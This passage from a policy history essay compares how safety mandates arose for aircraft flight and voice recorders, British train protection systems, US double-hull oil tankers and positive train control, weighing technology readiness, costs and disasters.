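Warren's prototype had helped make the rule possible, since a judge is more likely to recommend something he knows can be built. But airlines needed dozens of identical units and a supplier to service them, which a company could provide more easily than a government laboratory. The laboratory could not earn much from licensing. Its patent attorney advised that it had disclosed too much in its own reports to get a valid patent. When talks with the British firm S. Davall & Sons broke down, the firm developed its own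 version and paid only a single sum toward the laboratory's costs. By 1968, according to Museums Victoria, 13 airlines had Davall's recorder.

It is debatable whether Australia passed up a better machine. Steel wire survives fire better than magnetic tape, and the NTSB (1992) listed six accidents in three years in which heat destroyed the tape. But *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) notes that the wire in British recorders often snapped on impact and tangled, which made it tedious to put back in order.

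### The American rules

The United States required data recorders without waiting for an unexplained crash like the one at Mackay, but its first two attempts failed. After a series of crashes in the early 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, required a recorder, but wartime shortages forced it to repeal the rule in 1944. The Board's *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947) required recorders again on the grounds that they "are now available." The Board withdrew that rule the following year because the recorders were not reliable enough.

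The Civil Aeronautics Board made a third proposal to require flight recorders in November 1955, after hearing that a suitable instrument existed. Supporters thought recorders might have been of some value in about a quarter of the accidents that the Board's analysts had studied. Opponents put the share much lower and estimated that equipping the scheduled airlines would cost about $9 million over five years. The Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) was a compromise that required recorders only on large airplanes certified to fly above 25,000 feet. The Board reasoned that nobody had much experience of airline flying at those heights, so the information would be more valuable there, and that the cost would be small compared with the price of the new airplanes. The timing in this case seems to have depended on when the device was ready rather than on a particular disaster.

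The recorders stored time, airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration. A separate stylus for each measurement scratched a line on a strip of metal foil, which moved at about 6 inches an hour. The last minute of a flight took up a tenth of an inch, and investigators read it through a microscope. Many early units sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where impact and fire destroyed the foil. Even a good recording could show that an airplane had dived, but not whether the pilot had pushed the controls forward. Grossi, a recorder specialist at the NTSB, writes that the early data could at best establish what had happened, but not why it had happened with much certainty.

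Voice recorders filled part of this gap. The FAA concluded in 1960 that they were feasible, proposed a rule in December 1963 and issued it in June 1964. The United States adopted the same requirement within about three years of Australia, so the Mackay crash may not have sped up the introduction of voice recorders by much.

Working flight recorders do not always reveal the cause of a crash. On December 31, 1968, another Viscount crashed near Port Hedland, Western Australia, killing 26 people. Both of its recorders worked, and they showed a normal flight until something catastrophic happened at about 7,000 feet. That narrowed the search, but five measurements and a voice tape could not show the fatigue crack in the wing that investigators identified as the cause.

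### From foil to 25 hours of sound

The foil recorder remained legal for about 30 years. In 1972 the United States began requiring more measurements and digital recording, but only for aircraft types certified after September 1969, so airlines could still equip a new Boeing 727 or 737 to the 1957 standard years later. The NTSB repeatedly asked for better recorders, and the FAA usually answered that they cost too much. *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1987), an FAA rule, required airlines to replace the foil recorders. By then, a review of accident and incident files from 1983 to early 1986 had found at least one faulty measurement on 48 percent of the foil recorders.

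Unexplained crashes again led regulators to require more data from flight recorders in the 1990s. In March 1991, a Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. FlightGlobal reported that the plane's recorder, which stored six measurements, gave no clue to the cause. After a similarly equipped 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, the NTSB urged airlines and the FAA to upgrade the recorders on every American 737 by the end of 1995. The FAA rejected that deadline. Its 1997 rule gave airlines until August 2001 to upgrade existing airliners, but it required recorders to capture the pilots' control movements and how the control surfaces responded. Airliners built after August 2002 must record 88 measurements.

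The voice recorder's main weakness was its short recording time. The original American standard required the recorder to keep only the last 30 minutes, and a later rule raised this to two hours. That is usually enough after a crash, because the loss of power stops the recording, but after a near miss the aircraft keeps flying and new audio overwrites the evidence.

In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to 100 feet and passed over two airplanes before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. In 2018 the NTSB recommended recorders that hold 25 hours of audio and listed 14 earlier events with the same problem.

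The technology was ready well before the American rule. In 2016, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, adopted a requirement for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on large commercial aircraft built from 2021. Europe adopted a similar requirement, and Congress followed in 2024. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) estimates that a 25-hour unit costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. The FAA could not say how many accidents the longer recordings would prevent, and it justified the rule on the grounds that better evidence might lead to better safety measures. It had proposed the requirement only for new aircraft, but Congress also ordered a retrofit. According to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, existing airliners must comply by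 May 16, 2030.

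## Why did Britain fit the cheaper of two train protection systems?

In the 1990s, British governments could choose between two systems for dealing with trains that pass a red signal, an event known as a SPAD ("signal passed at danger"). Most SPADs do no harm, because engineers leave a stretch of clear track beyond the signal, called the overlap, where the train can still stop. The transport minister Lord Macdonald told Parliament that there were 643 SPADs in 1998–99, including 52 serious ones in which the train ran past the overlap (Hansard, 1999). Fatal accidents from SPADs happened less than once every two years, according to *The future for UK train protection systems*, Dyer's summary of the public inquiry that later compared the two systems.

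Until then the main defense was the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which British Rail installed between the 1950s and the 1980s. It sounds a warning in the cab as the train approaches a yellow or red signal, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. But once the driver cancels the warning, AWS will not stop the train, even if it passes a red signal.

### The two systems

Full automatic train protection (ATP) supervises a train's speed continuously. Equipment on the track sends the train its distance and speed limits. An onboard computer tracks the distance covered and calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer applies the brakes, usually long before the train reaches the signal.

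The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) checks the train only at chosen signals. It uses pairs of wire loops on the track, which transmit low-frequency radio signals:

1. Some distance before a red signal, the train passes over a loop that starts a timer on board.
2. If it reaches a second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast, and the brakes come on.
3. Another pair of loops at the signal itself applies the brakes at any speed if the train passes while the signal is red.

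Unlike with AWS, the driver cannot cancel the braking. How much protection this gives depends on the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Engineers assessed TPWS for a train that brakes at 12 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, with a standard overlap of 200 yards. If the train began braking only at the signal, it could stop within the overlap from speeds up to about 46 mph. The speed trap makes it brake earlier, which raises that maximum to 74 mph. From 125 mph, the train would need about 1,450 yards to stop, far more than the trap and the overlap provide.

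About a third of British track allowed speeds above 75 mph, and many trains could not brake as hard as TPWS required. TPWS also reused parts of AWS, which had a poor maintenance record. Because TPWS was not fail-safe, a fault could leave a train unprotected without the driver knowing.

### From Clapham to the 1999 regulations

In December 1988, a collision near Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. A wiring fault had kept a signal from turning red, so automatic train protection (ATP) would not have prevented the crash. British Rail was already developing ATP, and Anthony Hidden's inquiry still recommended fitting it across the network after pilot schemes on the Great Western and Chiltern lines.

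In 1995 the government dropped the national plan because of its cost. British safety law usually requires only what is "reasonably practicable," and regulators judge this partly by comparing the cost of a measure with the harm it would prevent. For train protection, this means calculating the cost per life saved.

Later figures allow a rough version of this calculation. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists six fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996 that ATP could have prevented. At its long-run average of about four deaths per accident, that is about 2.4 deaths a year. A system that cost £1 billion and prevented all such deaths for 30 years would save about 71 lives, at £14 million each. If TPWS cost £243 million, as estimated in 2000, and prevented 70 percent of the same deaths, it would save about 50 lives, at £5 million each.

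This leaves out injuries and maintenance, and it depends heavily on how often very bad crashes happen. Two crashes in the next four years killed 38 people, as many as would be expected in 16 years at the average rate. Smith (2002), in *The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000*, notes that experts for opposing parties at the later inquiries used the same methods but reached radically different conclusions.

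TPWS was less developed than ATP in 1995, so readiness cannot explain why it was chosen. ATP was unreliable but already on trial on two lines, while TPWS was only a proposal for something simple, cheap and quick to install. Development of TPWS slowed during the privatization of the railways, and by the time trials began in 1998 it had become much more complex and expensive than planned.

On September 19, 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died and 139 were injured, according to RailStaff's *Risk from trains passing red signals has been cut by 90%* (2017). The train carried both AWS and ATP, but neither was switched on. Staff had reported a fault in the AWS, but nobody had fixed it. ATP would have prevented the crash, but the train was going too fast for TPWS to have done so.

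The authorities decided in 1998 to make train protection compulsory. Southall may have influenced them, but the process seems to have begun earlier. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1999), the new government asked the Health and Safety Commission soon after the May 1997 election to propose any railway rules it thought necessary. The Commission recommended the train protection rule after a public consultation. *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* (1999) became law on July 30 and went before Parliament on August 10.

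The regulations prohibited running a train without a protection system in service on both the train and the track. They did not name TPWS, but ORR's *Train protection systems* explains that they allow two levels of protection and that TPWS meets the lower one. The regulations were written as a performance standard, but the industry had already chosen TPWS. By then TPWS had a written and tested specification, the third step on the readiness scale.

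### What Ladbroke Grove changed

On October 5, 1999, eight weeks after the regulations went before Parliament, a Thames Trains commuter service leaving Paddington station in London passed two yellow signals and then a red one at Ladbroke Grove. It continued 700 meters into the path of a Great Western express. Thirty-one people died, including both drivers. AWS should have sounded three warnings, and the Thames driver appears to have canceled all of them. Railway inspectors concluded within days that TPWS would have prevented the collision.

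The 1999 regulations made TPWS compulsory before the joint inquiry that followed Ladbroke Grove published its report on March 29, 2001 (WiredGov, *Rail Inquiries*). People often reverse this order. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), wrote that TPWS installation "happened quickly after the Uff-Cullen recommendations," which were the inquiry's proposals (ORR, 2021). That may be a fair description of the fitting, but it can give the impression that the inquiry led to the mandate. A chapter of ORR's safety strategy describes the 1999 regulations as mandating the inquiry's approach.

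The crash did speed up the work. The regulations gave the industry until the end of 2003, but at a rail safety summit on November 30, 1999, Railtrack, the private company that owned the track and signals, agreed to aim to equip 12,000 sites by the end of 2002. Train operators promised to equip a third of their trains by the end of 2001, three-quarters by the end of 2002 and the rest a year later, according to Hansard (2000). Inspectors also banned use of the signal that the Thames driver had passed at red until Railtrack made it safer, and ordered extra controls at the 21 other signals that drivers most often passed at red.

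The day after the crash, Deputy Prime Minister John Prescott asked Sir David Davies, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, to recommend a national strategy. Davies reported in February 2000. According to Railway Gazette, he wanted TPWS fitting to continue, with a second speed trap at important signals on faster lines. This version, TPWS+, could stop trains traveling at up to 100 mph and would raise Railtrack's cost from £193 million to £263 million. Equipping the trains would cost another £50 million.

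Davies recommended full protection through the European Train Control System (ETCS) for lines with speeds above 100 mph. European law already required ETCS on upgraded high-speed routes, so extending British Rail's incompatible ATP made little sense. He admitted he was "a little uneasy" about an interim system that did not lead to the long-term one. The political attention also led operators to run the old ATP pilot systems, which they had often left switched off, almost all the time by early 2000.

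### The families' objection and the joint inquiry

Professor John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, and Lord Cullen, who was leading the one into Ladbroke Grove, held a joint inquiry into train protection in September and October 2000. The government told them it would consider any recommendation, including one to abandon TPWS. The table compares the options, using estimates from Davies and the inquiry.

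| | TPWS | Full automatic protection |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | £243 million in early 2000; over £450 million in the inquiry's report | £1 billion to £2 billion for ETCS |
| Fatal SPAD accidents it would prevent | About 70 percent | All 23 between 1967 and 2019, by Evans's classification |
| Southall | Not prevented | Prevented if switched on |
| Ladbroke Grove | Prevented | Presumably prevented if fitted to the Thames train |
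| Time to fit | Until the end of 2003 | About a decade for ETCS |

John Hendy, the lawyer for the passengers and bereaved families, called TPWS "a second-rate, stop-gap system" that left the risk of a catastrophic high-speed collision. The families' lawyers wanted ATP or ETCS instead. Rail user groups feared that once companies had paid for TPWS, they would put off buying anything better. The inquiry took this fear seriously, because the cheapest option for the companies was to wait until existing signals and trains wore out, which could delay ETCS for 30 years.

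The Independent's *Inquiry team supports cheap rail safety system* reported the reply from the inquiry's own counsel, Ian Burnett, that stopping the program would put lives at risk while the country waited for ETCS. He argued that it would also divert money and skilled staff from other safety work in a "grossly disproportionate way" to lines where trains did not exceed 75 mph. The newspaper also reported evidence that TPWS would have prevented neither crash, but the final report agreed with the inspectors that it would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash.

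Uff and Cullen accepted most of the criticism. They had "considerable reservations" about how well TPWS would work and expected it to cut deaths from SPADs by about two-thirds. They let the fitting continue mainly because they did not think canceling it would bring ETCS any sooner. Trials of the simpler versions of ETCS were only planned or under way in Europe, its most advanced version did not yet exist as a working system, and Britain had few experienced signal designers. Even with unlimited money, the families' preferred system would have taken years to protect most passengers, so readiness was a stronger argument for TPWS than it had been in 1995.

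The inquiry acknowledged that full protection would cost many times what a cost-per-life calculation could justify, but found a general consensus for it anyway, because the public regarded catastrophic rail accidents as intolerable. It therefore called for new regulations to require ETCS for trains traveling above 100 mph. Dyer gives the proposed deadline as 2010, while Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* gives 2008. Both dates proved far too optimistic, and most of the network still lacks full protection.

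### The effect on risk

The industry finished fitting TPWS in 2004, according to the reference page *Train Protection & Warning System (TPWS)*. The equipment now covers about 40 percent of the main-line network, mostly at junctions and other high-risk places. In its *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, estimates that TPWS has cut the combined risk from SPADs, speeding and buffer-stop collisions by 60 percent.

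Broader figures are more impressive but include the effects of other changes, such as better driver training. RailStaff reported in 2017 that the risk from SPADs had fallen by more than 90 percent in 20 years. A minister told Parliament that the most serious SPADs had fallen by 70 percent in 18 months, but that TPWS did not account for all of the fall (Hansard, 2003).

The accident record gives better evidence that something specific to SPADs changed. Fatal accidents that ATP could not have prevented fell fairly steadily, from 16 in 1967–1971 to 4 in 1992–1996 and 1 in 1997–2001, so British railways were becoming safer well before TPWS. But accidents in which a train passes a signal and meets another on a conflicting route, the kind TPWS mainly targets, did not decline over those years. Evans counts two or three fatal ones in every five-year period from 1967 to 2001 and none from 2002 to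 2019, when the earlier rate would have produced seven or eight. Better training and other measures may have prevented some of these, but the timing closely fits the installation of TPWS.

TPWS can apply a train's brakes but cannot improve the wheels' grip on the rails. RSSB cites two later collisions, near Salisbury in 2021 and at Talerddig in Wales in 2024, in which slippery rails contributed to trains passing their stopping points. One passenger died at Talerddig.

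## Why did American law name the double hull instead of limiting spills?

Britain's 1999 regulations let railways choose between train protection systems, but the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new large oil tankers to have a double hull. In a double hull, a second layer of steel separates the cargo from the outer hull at the bottom and sides. Congress passed the act after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil, but the idea of a double hull was much older.

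### The rejected proposals of the 1970s

In 1973 and 1978, the United States proposed that other countries join it in requiring double bottoms on new tankers. The United Nations shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), rejected the proposal both times. Opponents objected to the cost, and some argued that a flooded double bottom would make a stranded ship harder to refloat.

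The treaty that came out of those meetings, MARPOL, required separate tanks for ballast, the seawater an empty tanker carries to stay low in the water. Tankers had been carrying ballast in their cargo tanks and polluting the sea when they pumped it out. The new tanks greatly reduced that pollution, and builders had to place some of them along the hull as a partial shield. But they took up so much space that tankers became deeper, and in many designs the expected loss of oil in a grounding rose by up to 90 percent, according to the National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991). The Exxon Valdez, delivered in 1986, was a single-hull tanker of this kind.

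A month after the 1978 conference, the Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled 68 million gallons, six times as much as the Exxon Valdez, but no double-hull rule followed. The Transportation Research Board's *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001) ranks the Exxon Valdez 26th among the largest tanker spills since 1975. As with the midair collisions before Cerritos, the size of the disaster does not explain when the rule came. The location probably mattered more. The Alaskan spill was the largest ever in American waters, and Congress could set conditions for entering American ports without persuading other governments.

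### The Oil Pollution Act

The Act became law on August 18, 1990, and covered foreign ships as well as American ones. Its main dates were:

- Owners who ordered a tanker after June 30, 1990, or took delivery after January 1, 1994, needed a double hull to trade in American waters.
- Existing single-hull tankers had to leave on a schedule that ended on January 1, 2010.
- Ships that already had a double bottom or double sides could continue until 2015. So could single-hull tankers that unloaded at an offshore port, or into smaller ships more than 60 miles from the coast.

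Owners could retrofit a second hull, but few had reason to. Adding even just a double bottom, along with the other upgrades American rules would then require, could cost 40 to 50 percent as much as a new ship.

The Act also addressed spills directly. It raised the limit on what a spiller could owe to eight times its previous level, and removed the limit for gross negligence or for breaking federal safety rules. But liability applies only after a spill. A performance standard for new ships would have had to rely on predicted spills, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found no generally accepted way to compare two designs on that basis. In 1990, therefore, Congress could require double hulls but had no workable performance standard to use instead.

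About 600 tankers, a fifth of the larger ships in the world fleet, already had a double bottom, double sides or both. The double hull was therefore at the last step of the readiness scale, routine service, although few of the biggest crude oil carriers had one. The design was also easy to picture. William Gray, the vice chairman of the committee that wrote *Tanker Spills*, later joked about "the 535 naval architects in the U.S. Congress", who all knew what a double hull looked like (Oil and Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*).

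### How the designs hold oil

When a rock punctures the bottom of a single-hull tanker, how much oil escapes depends mainly on pressure. Oil is lighter than seawater, but a loaded tanker's oil stands well above the waterline, so at the bottom of the tank the oil usually pushes out harder than the sea pushes in.

The supertanker in the Council's calculations is 30.4 meters deep from deck to keel and floats with 20.8 meters of its hull under water. Suppose its tanks are 98 percent full, so the oil stands 29.8 meters high, and that a cubic meter of oil weighs 0.85 metric tons and a cubic meter of seawater 1.025. The pressures at the bottom, in tons per square meter, are:

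oil inside = 29.8 × 0.85 = 25.3

water outside = 20.8 × 1.025 = 21.3

Oil flows out until the two pressures are equal, at which point the oil stands 21.3 ÷ 0.85 = 25.1 meters high. The tank has then lost 4.7 meters of oil, or about 16 percent of its cargo. If the ship is stuck on the rock, a falling tide lets more oil out. A worked example of the international method, published by the Nippon Foundation, repeats the calculation for a tide 2.5 meters lower. A drop of that size would raise the loss here to about 26 percent.

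A double hull leaves an empty space between the outer hull and the cargo, so no oil escapes as long as the inner hull holds. A wider space prevents more spills. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that sets standards for ships, calculated for the Council that a 2-meter space under a supertanker's cargo would prevent any spill in 42 percent of groundings, and a 3.9-meter space in 86 percent. The sides are harder to protect, because another ship's bow can reach much farther in. A 2-meter space at the sides would prevent a spill in only 12 percent of collisions, and a 3-meter space in 20 percent.

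The mid-deck tanker has a single bottom, but a horizontal steel deck divides its cargo tanks into upper and lower ones. If the deck is 12 meters above the bottom, the oil in the lower tank presses down with 12 × 0.85 = 10.2 tons per square meter, while the sea presses up with 21.3. If a rock breaks the bottom, water pushes in and lifts the oil, which keeps it from flowing out. Even when the tide is lower, the water pressure is nearly twice the oil pressure. To protect against collisions, the design relies on ballast tanks along the sides, about twice as wide as those of a double hull.

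Waves, currents and the ship's own motion would still wash some oil out of a mid-deck tanker, so it would pollute a little in a gentle grounding that a double hull would survive without a spill. But in a violent grounding that tears through both layers of a double hull, the mid-deck tanker should lose less oil.

The Exxon Valdez grounding was violent. The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council, which manages the settlement money, gives an estimate that a double hull would have reduced the spill by more than half. Even then, millions of gallons could have escaped. The mid-deck design may have suited this accident better than the double hull, which Congress chose in response to it.

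### The 1991 comparison

The Coast Guard asked the National Research Council for a study after the Alaskan spill, but Congress passed the Act before the study was finished. The Council's committee reduced several dozen proposals to 17 designs. They included a flexible lining for cargo tanks and a "grinding bow" that would wear down rocks as the ship passed over them. The Council concluded that no design was best in every accident and called the double-hull requirement an interim step, but it also ranked the double hull among the best values for the money.

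The table compares the three main designs. The cost figures come from the study's economic chapter, *Benefits and Costs of Design Changes* (National Academies Press).

| | Single hull (MARPOL) | Double hull | Mid-deck with double sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle grounding | Spills oil | Usually spills nothing | Spills a little |
| Expected spill, supertanker | 100 percent | 29 percent | 28 percent |
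| Expected spill, small tanker | 100 percent | 56 percent | 47 percent |
| Added cost of US oil shipping | None | $712 million a year | $872 million a year |
| State of the design in 1990 | Routine service | Routine service, but few large crude carriers | Design studies and small-scale tests |

The designs that the committee priced would add about $340 million to $2 billion a year in costs, or at most about two cents per gallon of oil. The committee warned that its spill estimates depended heavily on assumptions about accidents, so the small differences between the double hull and the mid-deck tanker are weak evidence that either is better.

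The double hull was hard to justify on cost alone, according to the study's figures. In a typical year it would cost $134,000 to $216,000 for each ton of oil kept out of the sea. Studies of earlier spills put cleanup and environmental costs at $12,000 to $68,000 a ton, though the cost of the Exxon Valdez spill might reach $90,000 or more. The double hull would pay for itself only in a year with a very large spill, when its cost fell to $25,000 to $40,000 a ton. These comparisons omit much of the harm to wildlife, which nobody knew how to price. Congress, like the British inquiry into train protection, was willing to pay more to avoid a catastrophe than the calculation supported.

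The committee could not agree about the mid-deck tanker. Some members considered it a practical use of existing technology that would do better in some of the worst accidents. Others thought it unproven. A crack in the middle deck, or a valve left open between the upper and lower tanks, would make it perform like an ordinary single-bottom ship, and its crew could make more mistakes when loading. The National Research Council estimated that builders would need at least two years to develop it. Mitsubishi's detailed design study reached the committee in November 1990, three months after the Act became law. If Congress had waited, it would have had a second serious design to consider.

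### Why the Coast Guard and the IMO disagreed

The Act required the Secretary of Transportation to determine whether other designs would protect the sea at least as well as the double hull, and to report to Congress. This left a way to change the standard, but a much narrower one than an ordinary equivalency clause would have.

Unlike American law, the International Maritime Organization's new rules accepted either a double hull or a mid-deck on tankers above 5,000 deadweight tons, a measure of how much weight a ship can carry. The rules took effect on July 6, 1993, and let existing single-hull tankers trade until they were 25 to 30 years old (Oil and Gas Journal's *IMO group approves enhanced design rules for tankers*).

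In 1992, the Coast Guard advised Congress that only the double hull met the American standard. It accepted that some alternatives would spill less oil on average and in the worst accidents, but all of them were more likely than a double hull to spill something. The Coast Guard gave the likelihood of any spill the most weight because the Clean Water Act states that there should be no discharge of oil into American waters. The same year, the United States formally declared that it did not accept the IMO rules.

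Supporters of the mid-deck tanker cared more about the total amount of oil spilled and about the largest spills. They also argued that its wide side tanks were easier to enter and maintain. A double hull has up to three times as much steel surface exposed to corrosion as a single hull, in narrow spaces that are hard to inspect. Some designers argued more broadly that nobody would invent a better ship if the law recognized only one design.

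Neither the IMO nor the Coast Guard had a good way to compare the designs. The IMO scored each one by combining the chance of no spill, the average spill size and the size of the worst spills. According to the Transportation Research Board, the IMO chose the weights so that the double hull and the mid-deck would score equally. The Coast Guard used the same three measures but had no formula for weighing them. Both relied on damage records from a few dozen accidents, nearly all involving single-hull ships.

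The American position prevailed in practice, and by 2001 nobody had built a mid-deck tanker. Most tankers might call at an American port at some point, so owners had little reason to buy a ship that could not. The design could also expose an owner to claims for the small spills it allowed.

### Problems with the new ships

Congress required two hulls but did not specify how builders should arrange the tanks inside them. Some builders saved money by leaving out the wall that normally divides a tanker's cargo space down the middle. In the 1990s about 60 percent of double-hull tankers below 160,000 deadweight tons had undivided tanks in at least part of the cargo space.

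The National Research Council's 1998 review of the law, *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation*, calculated how 27 tankers would perform after an accident that broke the outer hull (in the chapter "Design, Construction, Operation, and Maintenance of Double-Hull Vessels"). Double-hull ships were four to six times as likely as single-hull ships to spill nothing, and their average spill was a quarter to a third as large. But double-hull ships without the dividing wall would spill about twice as much on average as those with it, and in the worst accidents some of them would do worse than single-hull ships of the same size.

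Undivided tanks also made ships less stable, because liquid in a wide, partly filled tank runs to one side when the ship tilts. Four of the 15 double-hull designs could become unstable while loading or unloading, and one could lean as far as 15 degrees. The single-hull ships did not have this problem. All the double-hull designs with poor spill results met every American and international rule. Regulators and the companies that set ship standards had largely dealt with the problem by 2001, but a limit on predicted spills would have excluded the worst of these designs earlier.

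Congress asked in 1998 for a better way to compare designs, and the Transportation Research Board published one in 2001. It has three steps:

1. Put both ships through the same simulated collisions and groundings, and calculate the damage and the oil lost.
2. Estimate how far that oil would spread and how much shoreline it would reach.
3. Compare the two ships accident by accident, instead of comparing their averages.

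In its trial, the committee simulated 80,000 accidents with single-hull and double-hull ships, and 11,200 spills in different weather at four American locations. A spill of 50 million gallons did only about eight times as much damage as one of 500,000 gallons, so the smaller spill did more damage per gallon. This gives some support to the Coast Guard's concern with small spills, but not to choosing a design solely on how well it avoids any spill. The committee recommended testing the mid-deck tanker next. A performance standard had lacked such a method in 1990, but by 2001 owners had already invested heavily in double hulls.

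### Erika and Prestige

Two oil spills off Europe sped up the phase-out of the remaining single-hull tankers. In December 1999, the 24-year-old Erika broke in two in a storm off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. The European Union and the IMO responded with a faster phase-out, ending in 2015. In November 2002, a storm off northwestern Spain damaged the hull of the 26-year-old Prestige. The ship broke up six days later, after the authorities had ordered it away from the coast, and spilled more than 60,000 tons. In 2003, the European Union banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and moved the final date for most other single-hull tankers up to 2010. The IMO adopted a similar timetable, with some exceptions until 2015.

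Both ships' hulls failed in bad weather, not in a grounding or collision, the accidents double hulls are meant for. Arthur McKenzie, who directed the Tanker Advisory Center in New York and supported double hulls, had told a conference years earlier that about half of all spilled oil came from loaded tankers that sank after a fire, an explosion or a storm. His center could not tell whether double hulls would have prevented those losses (Oil and Gas Journal's *Double Hulls, Officer Training Key Tanker Safety Issues*). The faster phase-out probably helped, because it sent old ships to the scrapyard. Stricter inspections or an age limit would have addressed the cause more directly, but governments already had a double-hull timetable and only had to change the dates.

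### How much the double hull contributed

Large tanker spills have become rare. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation recorded about 25 spills a year of more than 700 tons in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s. By far the largest drop came before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Tanker accidents' share of all oil spilled in American waters fell from about 24 percent in the 1980s to about 10 percent in the 1990s. The Transportation Research Board judged that double hulls could not have contributed much to the improvement by then, because too few were in service. In early 2001 they still made up only 39 percent of the world fleet by carrying capacity.

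Other parts of the Act took effect sooner. It tightened rules on crews, traffic control and spill planning, and required tugs to escort single-hull tankers through Prince William Sound. The National Research Council found that shipping companies had changed how they operated, particularly because of the new liability. Oil companies that hired tankers also inspected them more often and shared the results. The Council could not separate the effect of double hulls from the effects of these changes.

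In 2011, the economists Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin made a more direct estimate from records of American accidents between 2001 and 2008. They found that a double hull reduced the size of a spill by an average of 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. The tanker figure is close to the 1991 study's prediction. Both figures measure only the reduction in spill size once an accident has happened, so they do not count the accidents that better crews, escort tugs and the fear of unlimited liability prevented.

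## What happens when the law demands equipment that is not finished?

Double hulls were already in service when Congress required them in 1990, but in 1970 and 2008 it ordered safety equipment that engineers had not finished. Aircraft owners installed the emergency locator transmitters required in 1970 more or less on time, but most of the transmitters failed in crashes. Railroads finished installing positive train control (PTC), required in 2008, five years after the original deadline.

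### The order to install PTC

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth neighborhood of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people and injured more than 100. Investigators believe the engineer missed the signal because he was texting. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which made positive train control (PTC) compulsory, became law on October 16, less than five weeks later.

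Congress could move that fast because it already had a bill. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 overview, *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, traces the bill partly to a January 2005 collision in Graniteville, South Carolina. A switch left in the wrong position sent a train onto a side track, where it hit a parked train and released chlorine gas that killed nine people. The NTSB had been recommending automatic train control since about 1970.

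The Act requires a system that prevents collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones, and movement through a switch in the wrong position, but it does not name any equipment. Railroads had until December 31, 2015, to install the system on main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous toxic chemicals, at first about 70,000 miles of track. Each railroad's system also had to work with the trains of other railroads.

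The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, followed the work for years. GAO's *Rail Safety* (2010) explains how the parts work together:

1. A control center tells the train how far it may go and at what speed.
2. A computer on the locomotive works out where the train is, from satellite positioning or from transponders in the track, and compares this with a stored map of the line.
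3. Trackside units report by radio how the signals and switches ahead are set.
4. The computer continually recalculates the distance the train needs to stop. If the engineer does not slow down in time, it applies the brakes.

The last step is difficult because a heavy freight train can take several miles to stop, depending on its weight, the slope and the state of its brakes. If the computer allows too much stopping distance, it will stop trains unnecessarily and delay traffic on the line.

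In 2008, Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had PTC in routine service on parts of two lines, but there was only a working prototype for the national freight network. Amtrak had been installing its own version between Washington and Boston since 2000 and had a different one on a line in Michigan. The Washington–Boston version relied on signal displays in the cab, which many freight locomotives lacked, and it could not work on the 13,000 miles of affected freight track that had no signals. The government and the railroads started a joint project in 2001 to develop a version that different companies could share, but ended it in 2006 without success.

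### Why the railroads missed the deadline

American railroads routinely run trains on one another's track. One large freight railroad had 260 other companies using its lines. Each locomotive therefore had to work with the trackside equipment of every railroad whose track it might use, which required common technical standards. In August 2010, nearly two years after the Act, the industry had finished 3 of about 40 standards. Without the rest, suppliers could not complete the radios and software.

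PTC had more than 20 major components. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reports that some had existed in some form before the Act, but nobody had designed or tested them for this purpose. The server for the control centers, which railroads had hoped to have in 2014, was still in final testing in September 2015. When engineers fixed a fault in one component, they often had to change and retest others. Laboratory tests found two safety-critical defects in the onboard software within a year, and railroads suspended their trials on regular trains. One small railroad found thousands of defects in its system.

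The radio link caused two further delays. The largest freight railroads had formed a company to buy radio frequencies, but in April 2015 more than half of the commuter railroads still lacked the frequencies they needed. The freight railroads had also put up about 10,000 radio poles without the environmental and historic reviews that federal law requires, including notice to Native American tribes. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission asked them to stop building while it worked out a faster review. The railroads said this delayed them by at least a year. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, told GAO that it had not foreseen the problem.

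According to *Positive Train Control*, Fleming's 2018 testimony to a Senate committee, railroads that had the parts still had to test the system in the laboratory, in the field, on trains in regular service, and with other railroads' trains. Each railroad that owned track then had to send the FRA a safety plan of about 5,000 pages and wait for approval. The FRA took about seven months to review the first plan, and in 2015 it had 13 people to give railroads technical support.

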